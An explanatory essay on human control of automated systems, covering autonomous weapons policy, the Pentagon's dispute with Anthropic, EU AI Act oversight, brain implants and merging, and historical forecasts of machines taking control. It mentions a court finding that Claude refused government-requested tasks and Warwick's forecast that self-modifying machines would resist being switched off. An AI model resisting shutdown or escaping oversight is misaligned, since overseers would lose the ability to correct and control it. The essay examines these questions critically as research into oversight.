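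Tracking can still fail during those 200 seconds. The warship might surrender, or it might launch decoys that divert the missile towards another vessel. Such a diversion probably happened in 1982, during the Falklands War, when two Argentine missiles hit the container ship Atlantic Conveyor after British warships had put out decoys. A data link for aborting the attack would help only if somebody noticed the problem in time.

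Now suppose the officer sends a drone to search an area 5 km by 5 km for an hour and attack any military vehicle. A car at 50 km/h crosses the area in six minutes, so the officer soon no longer knows who is there. The drone reacts to its camera images, but a truck full of prisoners may look just like one full of ammunition. Tracking therefore fails whenever the software can't detect the reason not to attack.

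Tracing might still succeed. An officer who knew the drone could hit the wrong truck and sent it anyway is clearly responsible. So is whoever launched the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, if they knew its limits. But having someone to blame afterwards doesn't mean anyone was in control at the time, so tracing alone is not enough.

The drone would do better on tracking if it searched over open sea, for ten minutes instead of an hour, and attacked only ships that transmitted a warship's radar signals. Whether a human approves an attack does not determine how well a weapon does on tracking. The Patriot crew approved the shot at the Tornado to stop an enemy missile, but the computer's criteria did not track that reason.

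The two conditions are more useful for explaining why a weapon is out of control than for setting a limit. They don't specify how long a search may last or whose reasons count when a commander and the public disagree. Liu and Xu note that meaningful human control is not yet part of the laws of war, and that the United States criticises the concept as subjective.

### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

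The American wording is no more precise. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Phalanx and similar systems that defend crewed ships don't need that review. The directive also doesn't cover mines, which are arguably the oldest weapons that attack without anyone choosing the victim.

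That wording does not reserve any particular function for a person. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the department read the policy as allowing human judgement in place of human beings. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the text does not require this.

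President Trump ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published a replacement since. The Pentagon has already revised a targeting manual, in April, and in it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. People would then be on the loop, supervising the system, instead of in the loop, approving its actions. The Pentagon also suggests in the manual that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but didn't say which decisions those are.

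Anthropic tried to set a firmer limit by contract. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but the company refused to allow two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Arkin could accept that objection, because it is about performance. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* puts the cost, by Anthropic's account, at billions of dollars in lost business.

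The company's lawsuits have had mixed results. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and blocked a government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and defence contract work. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the ruling.

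The majority worried that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that restrictions trained into the model had already stopped it from doing things that government users requested. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that is open about its limits. The court did not decide whether software may choose targets, but its ruling shows that a supplier's veto does little to restrain a customer who can buy a similar product elsewhere.

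Congress could set a limit that doesn't depend on suppliers. At the time of NOTUS's report, a Senate defense bill would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Like the existing policy, the bill did not define those levels, but if it became law, a defense secretary could not change the requirement alone.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

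Governments have discussed international limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty restricts mines and bans blinding lasers, but has no rules specifically for autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, its expert group agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument, but did not decide whether it should be legally binding.

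According to the ICRC's paper, the July draft of those elements would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft also calls for human judgement and control, realistic testing, and predictable, traceable weapons. These requirements come close to tracking and tracing, though the draft would still let software select a target within limits people set.

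The ICRC wanted two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other, which negotiators had removed from an earlier version, would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus, whose status changes more easily than a warship's. The bus is a lawful target while soldiers use it but becomes a protected civilian object again afterwards, and a machine can't detect the change.

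On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China abstained and says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, which does not commit it to anything now.

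The United States argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty. The speed at which drones change in Ukraine, within months, gives the second argument some support, but the American plan weakened it by allowing five years to write the rules. Russia held up the opening session by demanding that observers speak last. Seven countries, with Brazil and Austria among the leaders, proposed immediate negotiations on a treaty, and roughly 100 states supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press.

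The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Early on 21 November, delegates agreed that the expert group would develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News. The ICRC called the agreement a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes beyond discussion, but the states that opposed a treaty can still block one in 2028.

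Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, for example through the General Assembly. Campaigners against landmines worked outside the same convention in the 1990s, and most countries joined the ban that followed. The United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia announced that they would leave it. Such a treaty can change what most armies buy, but members may leave if they expect to fight a country that never joined.

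### Nuclear launch

The largest powers have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use these weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. The Lima statement was the first of its kind between the United States and China, but it was two sentences in a meeting summary, defined no terms and had no legal force.

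A US law passed the following month made it policy that AI should not undermine the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The Senate defence bill of 2026 would go further and forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

All these commitments reserve the decision for humans, but none of them keeps machines out of gathering and analysing the information behind it. Stanislav Petrov's warning system went wrong at those earlier stages. A president with ten minutes to decide and only software's assessment of what is coming would satisfy the Lima statement but would have little basis for questioning that assessment.

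A rule that requires human control might still allow a system like Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built in the 1980s. Former officers have said it would give a small crew in a bunker the power to launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the crew lost contact with their leaders. People would still make the decision, but they would be junior officers who had never expected to make it and had almost no information of their own.

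### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific about what a supervisor needs. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI in products such as medical devices. The Act excludes military systems.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as the circumstances require, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Another article requires the organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

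Article 14 reserves a decision for people only when a system identifies someone from a distance, for instance by matching a face on camera. Nobody may act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, though police and border authorities can be exempt where this would be disproportionate under the law. All other high-risk systems require only a person on the loop.

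The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Laws rarely recognize psychological findings, but awareness is a weak remedy, since training about the bias only partly helped the students in Skitka's experiments. The Act sets no minimum time for each decision, so an employer could train its staff fully and still give them 15 seconds per case.

Other European rules can give companies a reason to appoint a supervisor in name only. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law gives people certain rights only if a decision is based "solely on automated processing". A lender could try to avoid the duties that come with those rights by having an employee approve whatever the program recommends. The EU's highest court limited this tactic in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if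 the lender relies heavily on it. A lender whose employee rarely departs from the score may therefore still have those duties.

Nobody knows how well Article 14 works, because it doesn't apply yet. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The same law postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

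### Whether anyone could check

A rule that reserves a decision for a person is easier to write than to enforce, since an inspector has to find out what the person did:

| Rule | What it reserves for people | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgement, at no fixed stage | Test results and approvals, mostly inside the Pentagon |
| ICRC's proposed ban | Selecting people as targets | Software, attack logs, wreckage |
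| Biden–Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Almost none that the other country could see |
| Article 14, most systems | The ability to override and stop | Designs, training records, tests of overseers |
| Article 14, remote identification | Confirmation by two people | Time-stamped records of both confirmations |

The requirement for two confirmations is the easiest to check, but a record of approval doesn't show that anyone examined the match. Inspectors could learn more from the timing. Two officers who confirm 200 matches in ten minutes have spent an average of three seconds on each. Regulators could also require companies to plant known errors and report how many their overseers catch. Unlike checking for a stop button, that would test whether oversight is effective, as Article 14 requires.

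Weapons are harder to inspect because the same drone can wait for a pilot's confirmation or attack without it, depending on its software. An army could pass an inspection and then install an update that lets its drones attack without confirmation. The parts missing from the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia showed that nobody had piloted that drone to its target, but a drone with a link to a pilot may still have chosen its target by itself.

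Tamper-proof logs would be better evidence. They could record what the sensors detected, who approved the attack and what that person saw. An army could keep them for its own investigations without showing them to the enemy, and let a neutral body examine them after a disputed strike. But it would have little reason to allow this examination if it expected the logs to disprove its account.

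## Merging people with machines

Supervising a more capable machine is difficult, so several scientists and entrepreneurs have proposed that people merge with it instead. Merging can mean working in a team with a computer, wearing or implanting devices, or replacing parts of the brain. Human-computer teams have produced results for decades and implants have a small number of users, but nobody has yet tried replacing parts of the brain.

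### The original proposals

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a partnership between people and computers like that of a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it and relies on it for food. He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do this work while people set the goals, proposed hypotheses and judged the results. People would also handle very unlikely situations for which the computer had no routine. Bainbridge later argued that people do this job badly after long periods of watching.

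Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking, and wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that by 1980 machines could do much of the thinking that mattered to the military on their own. That left about 15 years for the partnership, though Licklider added that it might be 10 or 500.

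The word "cyborg" dates from 1960. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) wanted to adapt astronauts to space instead of surrounding them with an artificial Earth. One of their designs measures a person's blood pressure, compares it with a value suited to the conditions, and releases a drug to reduce the difference. Cruise control uses the same kind of feedback loop to regulate a car's speed. The purpose was to give people more freedom, since an astronaut who has to keep adjusting equipment to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine". But Clynes and Kline also considered an astronaut who becomes psychotic and refuses medication. They proposed that a crewmate or somebody on Earth should be able to override the refusal by triggering the dose remotely.

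Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who had forecast that machines would come to dominate people, experimented on himself. In 1998 a doctor put an identifying chip in his arm that opened doors and switched on lights in his university building. In 2002 surgeons connected 100 electrodes to a nerve in the same arm, and he used them to move a robotic hand in England while he was in New York. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect human brains to computers in the 2030s, after which the non-biological part of a person's thinking would gradually become the larger part.

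Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, partly to help people keep up with AI. According to Scientific American, he believes speaking and typing are too slow a connection to a computer, which he calls a "bandwidth problem". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues more broadly that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless they merge with machines faster.

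Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a merge between people and AI "probably our best-case scenario" in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, so people and AI should become one team. The merge might involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-implant company valued at $850 million before it had fully launched, according to The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race*.

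Altman's argument has a gap, because connecting a person to a machine does not give the two the same goals. As evidence that the merge had already begun, he wrote that phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He found the algorithms' influence on him very hard to resist. These are examples of people losing control through a closer connection, so they support his claim that a merge is under way better than his hope that it will turn out well.

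### Teams: the example of chess

Chess gives some idea of how long a human partner stays useful, because the results are public and the rules define success. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers. A month later, in June 1998, the two drew 3–3 in León, Spain, in a match in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, which is plausible, though six games are too few to be sure.

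In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Hydra, a chess supercomputer that decisively beat a leading grandmaster the same year, did not reach the final rounds. Kasparov credited the amateurs' method. They had learned which programs to trust in which kinds of position, and used one program to check another. So eight years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people who played fairly weak chess could still improve on the best programs by managing them well.

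Skill at managing a chess program's weaknesses loses its value once the program has few left. In a widely quoted count from a 2014 freestyle event, human-computer teams won 53 games and unaided programs won 42, but we cannot tell which did better without knowing how many games each side played. Programs have since become much stronger, especially at judging quiet positions, where people used to contribute most.

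Human-computer teams now compete mainly in correspondence chess, whose international federation lets players use programs and gives them days to think about each move. In recent world championship finals, nearly all the games have been draws. The usual rating formula shows how little room this leaves for human skill. A player who scores a share S of the available points has a rating advantage of

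400 · log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

over the opponents. Someone who wins one game out of 16 and draws the rest scores 53%, an advantage of about 22 points. The best programs are several hundred points stronger than the best people, so the program contributes far more than whatever separates one player from another.

Even those 22 points may not come from human judgement. Everyone in the tournament has a program, and the winner may have used a faster computer or let it run longer. A better test would include an unaided program with the same equipment and the same time per move. Players may help by choosing complicated openings or deciding which positions the program should analyse for longer. But if they replace a strong program's move with their own, they probably make the play worse more often than better, as people did in the decision-making experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined.

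In chess, the human partner was clearly useful for at least eight years after Deep Blue, and perhaps for twice that. The longer figure is close to Licklider's guess of 15 years for thinking in general. Other work may be different, because in chess the rules set the goal and the person doesn't have to choose one. For example, a patient who can't judge a surgeon's technique still has to decide whether to have the operation.

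### How an implant turns brain activity into commands

A brain-computer interface is a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands, or sends signals into the brain. Recent implants for paralysed people mostly record brain activity. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons in the part of the brain that controls movement still fire, but the signal never reaches the muscles. Electrodes pick up the neurons' electrical pulses, and a computer counts them many times a second. A program called a decoder converts the counts into a command. Researchers train the decoder by asking the person to attempt known movements and recording the pattern of pulses that goes with each.

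A simple decoder for moving a cursor adds up the evidence from many neurons:

v = w₁(n₁ − b₁) + w₂(n₂ − b₂) + …

Here v is the cursor's speed to the right, n is how often a neuron is firing, b is how often it fires at rest, and w is a weight learned in training. Suppose one neuron fires 10 times a second at rest and 20 times a second when the person tries to move right. With a weight of 0.3, its signal moves the cursor right at 3 centimetres a second. A single neuron is unreliable, so decoders combine dozens or hundreds of signals. The person watches the cursor and corrects its course, which makes them part of the control loop.

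The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type* describes an implant that lets paralyzed people type by attempting finger movements. Each of the ten fingers has three positions (up, down and curled), and the 30 combinations cover the alphabet, a space and some punctuation. A neural network identifies the attempted movement, and a language model corrects the resulting text. The faster of two users reached 110 characters a minute, or about 22 words, with 1.6% of words wrong.

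Decoding attempted speech is faster. The decoder estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model finds the words that fit them best. Speeds need to be read together with errors, however. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review of the field, gives a record of 78 words a minute, and *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* adds that a quarter of those words were wrong. The most convincing results come from Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, who reported in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) on a man who used his implant at home:

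| What the person attempts | Words a minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, fastest system | 78 | 25% | 1,024 words |
| Speech, slightly slower system | 62 | 24% | 125,000 words |
| Speech, home user | 56 | Under 1% in tests | 125,000 words |
| Finger movements | 22 | 1.6% | Spells each word |

By comparison, people type about 36 words a minute on a smartphone and speak about 160 in conversation.

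The home user, Casey Harrell, is paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Over nearly two years he used the system for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, produced almost 2 million words and kept a full-time job. He marked 92% of his 183,060 sentences as at least mostly correct. The figure of under 1% comes from tests in which he read words off a screen, which is easier than everyday conversation. Still, nobody had previously shown such accurate speech decoding over such a long period of independent use.

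To score cursor control, researchers often ask people to select squares on a grid. The result in bits per second is

log₂(N − 1) · (correct selections − wrong ones) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. On a grid of 900 squares, one correct selection a second gives about 9.8 bits a second. In a study that Chethan Pandarinath and colleagues published in 2017, the best of three participants averaged 3.7. Neuralink reports much higher rates. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, several of its users have reached 8 to 10 bits a second and one has exceeded 10. Neuralink says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse.

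These numbers mean little outside the test that produced them. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured a mouse at only about 5 to 6 bits a second, using a different task and formula. In the same test, Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, stayed below 0.5 bits a second, less than a tenth of the mouse's speed. The best implants are about as fast as a mouse, if Neuralink's figures are right.

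Few people have such implants. A 2024 review by Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 participants in trials since 1998. Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026 and more than 30 by November, when it said the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last, and that the implant is still experimental. Harrell is in BrainGate2, an older and smaller study with 27 planned participants, according to Vidal's *Une interface cerveau-machine utilisable à domicile de manière autonome*. These trials are for people with severe paralysis or speech loss, so they can show that an implant restores an ability but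 not that it would make a healthy person faster.

### Flying a simulated aircraft

A few people with brain implants have tried the kind of steering that machines now do better than people. Jan Scheuermann, who was paralysed from the neck down, had two sets of 96 electrodes implanted in her brain for a DARPA-funded project on controlling a robotic arm. Michael Kryger and colleagues reported in 2017 that she also used them to fly a simulated jet and a simulated propeller plane. Over six sessions, the researchers adjusted the controls until she could perform the manoeuvres they requested and avoid dives, spins and crashes. They judged her flying by watching it and did not compare her with someone flying by hand.

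In 2018 DARPA said that a paralysed man had controlled three simulated aircraft at once through a brain implant. The connection was far too slow for him to steer all three himself, so software probably did most of the steering while he chose where the aircraft should go. In 2025 Matthew Willsey and colleagues reported that another paralysed man had flown a virtual quadcopter around obstacles by trying to move different groups of fingers.

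A brain implant that bypassed the hand would not let a person react as fast as the racing drone Swift, which responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot. A command takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel from the brain to the hand muscles, which take perhaps another 50 to respond. Removing all of this delay would still leave the pilot at around 150 milliseconds, because most of the reaction time is spent seeing what has happened and choosing a response.

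### Whether a faster connection would help

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the brain does not have much more to communicate than the fingers can carry, contrary to what Musk assumes in his bandwidth argument. A good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second. Ten bits are equivalent to ten yes-or-no answers, which can single out one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, options. Markus Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

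Finger speed might be what limits the typist, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so a record holder who studied it for 5.5 seconds took in 65 / 5.5 = 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a pack of cards at about 18 bits a second. Both rates are close to the typist's, though neither depends on finger speed.

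Ten bits a second is a rounded figure, and the paper's estimates range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and as much as 50 for recognising objects. The argument still holds across this range, because the senses take in about a billion bits a second and an implant that carried a thousand would still exceed what people produce. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him just as well. The prediction is more encouraging for Harrell, because a better implant could still nearly triple his rate. By the same method, his 56 words a minute carry about 4.7 bits a second, while normal conversation carries about 13.

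In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, by Matt Angle, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second if 14 joints can each take 10 positions and change 10 times a second. Angle has a commercial interest in the question because his company, Paradromics, makes high-capacity implants. His figure shows how much the body can do, but a person who decides to walk to the door doesn't consciously choose each angle of the knee.

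Angle's other replies are stronger. He argues that a simple device may not be able to read even a low output, just as a speed camera needs a detailed picture to read a number plate of only a few characters. He also objects to judging an interface only by the decisions it carries. Someone who throws a ball into a left or right hoop makes a one-bit choice, but telling a robot to throw it would not be the same experience. These are good reasons to build better implants for paralysed people, but they do not show that an implant would help anyone keep up with AI.

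Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three quantities that the bandwidth argument treats as one: how much a device can record, how many different brain states a decoder can tell apart, and how much a person can select, confirm and express. Adding electrodes directly increases the first. It also improves the other two initially, by reducing errors and bypassing damaged nerves, but the gains shrink as the person's own choices become the limit. Jiang leaves open whether the brain has a faster internal stream of plans that an implant could tap, since all the existing estimates come from people using ordinary bodies. He doubts that implants could load skills into the brain. Playing the piano depends on the player's own hands, senses and way of correcting errors, so a pattern copied from one pianist's brain would not fit another's.

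Output bandwidth matters even less for human control than these estimates suggest, because a veto takes only one bit. A perfect implant might have saved the Patriot crew in Iraq the fraction of a second it takes to press a button, but it would not have helped them recognize that the symbol on their screen was a British Tornado.

The numbers are worse for AI agents. Those on Anthropic's busiest internal platform made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or about 370 a second. A person limited to 10 bits a second could approve or reject at most 10 decisions a second, so giving the answers alone would take 37 people working day and night. They would also need time to read and think about each decision, and a faster way to give answers would not shorten that time.

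### Who controls the implant

The user of a brain implant may depend on its maker for as long as it stays in the body. Noland Arbaugh received the first Neuralink implant in January 2024, and within weeks it lost much of its signal when many of its threads pulled back from his brain. Engineers restored his control of a computer cursor by changing the software that interprets his brain signals. He could not have made that change himself, and anyone able to update the software remotely could also make it worse.

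Companies can also stop supporting a device. Second Sight sold retinal implants to more than 350 blind people, then ran short of money around 2020 and left them with hardware that it would no longer repair or improve. In an Australian trial, a woman with epilepsy came to rely on an implant that warned her of seizures. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and in 2013 surgeons removed the device although she wanted to keep it. These devices did simple jobs, but if someone relied on an implant for much of their thinking, a bankruptcy could do more harm, and the threat of withdrawal would give the maker considerable power.

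The user also needs to be able to reject the machine's output. Decoders use language models to fill in what the brain signals leave unclear, so some of the words on the screen come from statistics about how people usually write. Harrell can read a sentence and reject it. Jiang argues that this check becomes more important as decoders improve, because they will pick up words that the person considered, suppressed or merely read. A system that spoke without waiting for confirmation would be faster, but its user could not reject the words before they were spoken.

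Some implants change a person's judgement. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man with severe Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but made him so manic that he could not make responsible decisions. With the stimulator off, he could think clearly but was bedridden and needed nursing care. The doctors asked him while it was off, and he chose to live with it on in a psychiatric hospital. They could respect his choice because switching off the device restored his judgement. If an implant had replaced the part of his brain that he used to make decisions, switching it off would not have restored his independent judgement.

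Merging may make the human part quicker, but competition still creates an incentive to leave it out. Suppose a merged person takes one second to confirm each action, while a rival lets the same software act without confirmation. The rival will be faster whenever confirmation is the bottleneck. Similarly, an army with automatic drones can attack when jamming stops drones that need a human operator.

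### Replacing parts of the brain

Kurzweil's answer is to make the human part less biological. In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the American philosopher Susan Schneider objects that a person who did this might not survive it. She argues that even if the procedure went as planned, the patient who woke up could be someone else, despite remembering the past, recognising friends and saying that everything felt normal.

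Schneider argues mainly against the view that a person is a pattern of information, like a program that can move to new hardware. If that were true, a computer running an exact copy of someone's pattern would be that person. But a technician could make the copy without harming the original, leaving two people who could live separate lives and so can't both be the same individual. A defender of the pattern view can add that the process must be continuous, with new parts gradually replacing old ones. Schneider replies that nobody knows how gradual it has to be, or how much of a pattern can change before the person is gone. She also doubts that anyone yet knows whether a chip can support conscious experience.

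Functionalists define a mental state by the job it does. Pain, for them, is the state that results from injury and makes a person try to avoid further harm. On this view, replacing a neuron with a chip that does exactly the same job would not affect the mind. The philosopher David Chalmers supported this in 1995 with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that behave identically, so the person behaves the same throughout. If consciousness depended on biology, it would have to fade along the way or suddenly vanish. If it faded, a rational person would keep reporting bright colours while barely seeing them. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience would remain.

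That argument is about whether somebody would be conscious and leaves open whether they would be the same person. Functionalists often point out that the body replaces most of its material over the years, yet nobody thinks the person has died. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, argued in 1984 that survival in the strict sense matters less than people suppose. He thought it was about as good as surviving if a future person had the right continuity of memory, character and intentions with someone alive today. Schneider's copying problem is less worrying on Parfit's view, because two people can both be continuous with one earlier person.

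The functionalist argument that a person would survive having their neurons replaced by chips is most persuasive when the chips do exactly what the neurons did. But such chips would not make the person any better at supervising AI. To keep up, the person would need chips that gave them more memory, different reasoning or different desires, and the argument doesn't cover those changes. Small improvements may be harmless, as learning a language is. After many of them, though, most of the person's decisions could come from parts the original person never had. Asking the resulting being whether it was still the same person would not settle the question, because a replacement that believed it was the original would also say yes.

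## Forecasts that people will lose control

The proposals to merge people with machines respond to a forecast that people will otherwise lose control of the machines. That forecast is older than the computer. The people who made it gave several reasons, only some of which depend on a machine being more intelligent than a person.

### Why earlier writers expected it

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press in June 1863. He argued that machines were improving far faster than animals had, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people for food, repairs and reproduction. He called for every machine to be destroyed at once, and said that if this was impossible, people were already enslaved.

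The letter is at least partly a joke, and its last step doesn't work. People couldn't give up farming either, but that doesn't mean wheat governs them. A society that can't do without machines in general may still be able to switch off any particular one.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a more careful version of this forecast, which he had found in a book by Ray Kurzweil. It was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski argued that people would hand over decisions one at a time, because the machines decide better, until nobody could understand the decisions that keep society running. Switching the machines off would then amount to suicide. The argument does not assume that machines want power or that people knowingly give it up. Joy called Kaczynski's actions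 criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, thought that people might lose control of machines simply because machines act so fast. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but this understanding would come too late if it took longer than the machine needed to act. To stop a machine in time, its owner needs a switch and also information about what the machine is doing. Wiener compared an owner without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. In another example, a bottle factory runs at maximum output, and unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped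 it six months earlier.

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, had written a draughts program of the kind Wiener used as evidence, which could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He objected to Wiener's argument in a reply that September, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He denied that a machine has a will and said that any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from them. This answers Butler well but is a poor reply to Wiener, because the bottle factory does exactly what its owner specified. It is also less reassuring about modern neural networks, whose designers specify how the network learns but often can't predict what it will learn.

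Samuel (1981) returned to the argument two decades later in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. He called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", but noted that Wiener had badly underestimated computers in 1952, when he expected them to remain far simpler than the brain. Twenty years without a disaster were weak evidence against those fears, since few computers had yet acted on anything dangerous faster than people could check. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 were in much the position Wiener had described.

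Kurzweil (1993) also expected combat to become too fast for people to take part. In *May the Smartest Machine Win*, he described weapons that would use their tactics against each other within seconds or even milliseconds. He imagined two countries letting their machines fight in space and report who had won.

Other writers expected machines to surpass people by improving themselves. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea of a machine takeover to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good described how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could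 design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an intelligence explosion.

Good thought human survival depended on building this machine early. It would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. But he didn't explain how to make a machine docile, and the plan's safety depends on that. He had argued in 1962 that a machine could pursue a goal without feeling anything, since homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. In a 1998 note, which the author James Barrat later published, Good suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines.

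The engineer Kevin Warwick also based his forecast on competition. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that companies would keep automating to save money and armies would keep giving their weapons more autonomy to win. He also argued that machines that changed themselves in ways that helped them survive would be more likely to resist being switched off. John Durant, reviewing the book in the *New Statesman*, replied that people use machines, not the other way around. That was true in 1997, but Warwick was predicting what competition would lead to.

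### What they dated, and what happened

None of these writers gave a date for the loss of control itself. Most of them did date a technical step towards it, or passed on somebody else's date:

| Forecast made | What was expected, and by when | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Machine supremacy, "simply a question of time" | Untestable |
| Wiener's friends, 1960 | Master-level chess by 1970 to 1985 | Right: about 1983 |
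| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not by 2000 | Wrong |
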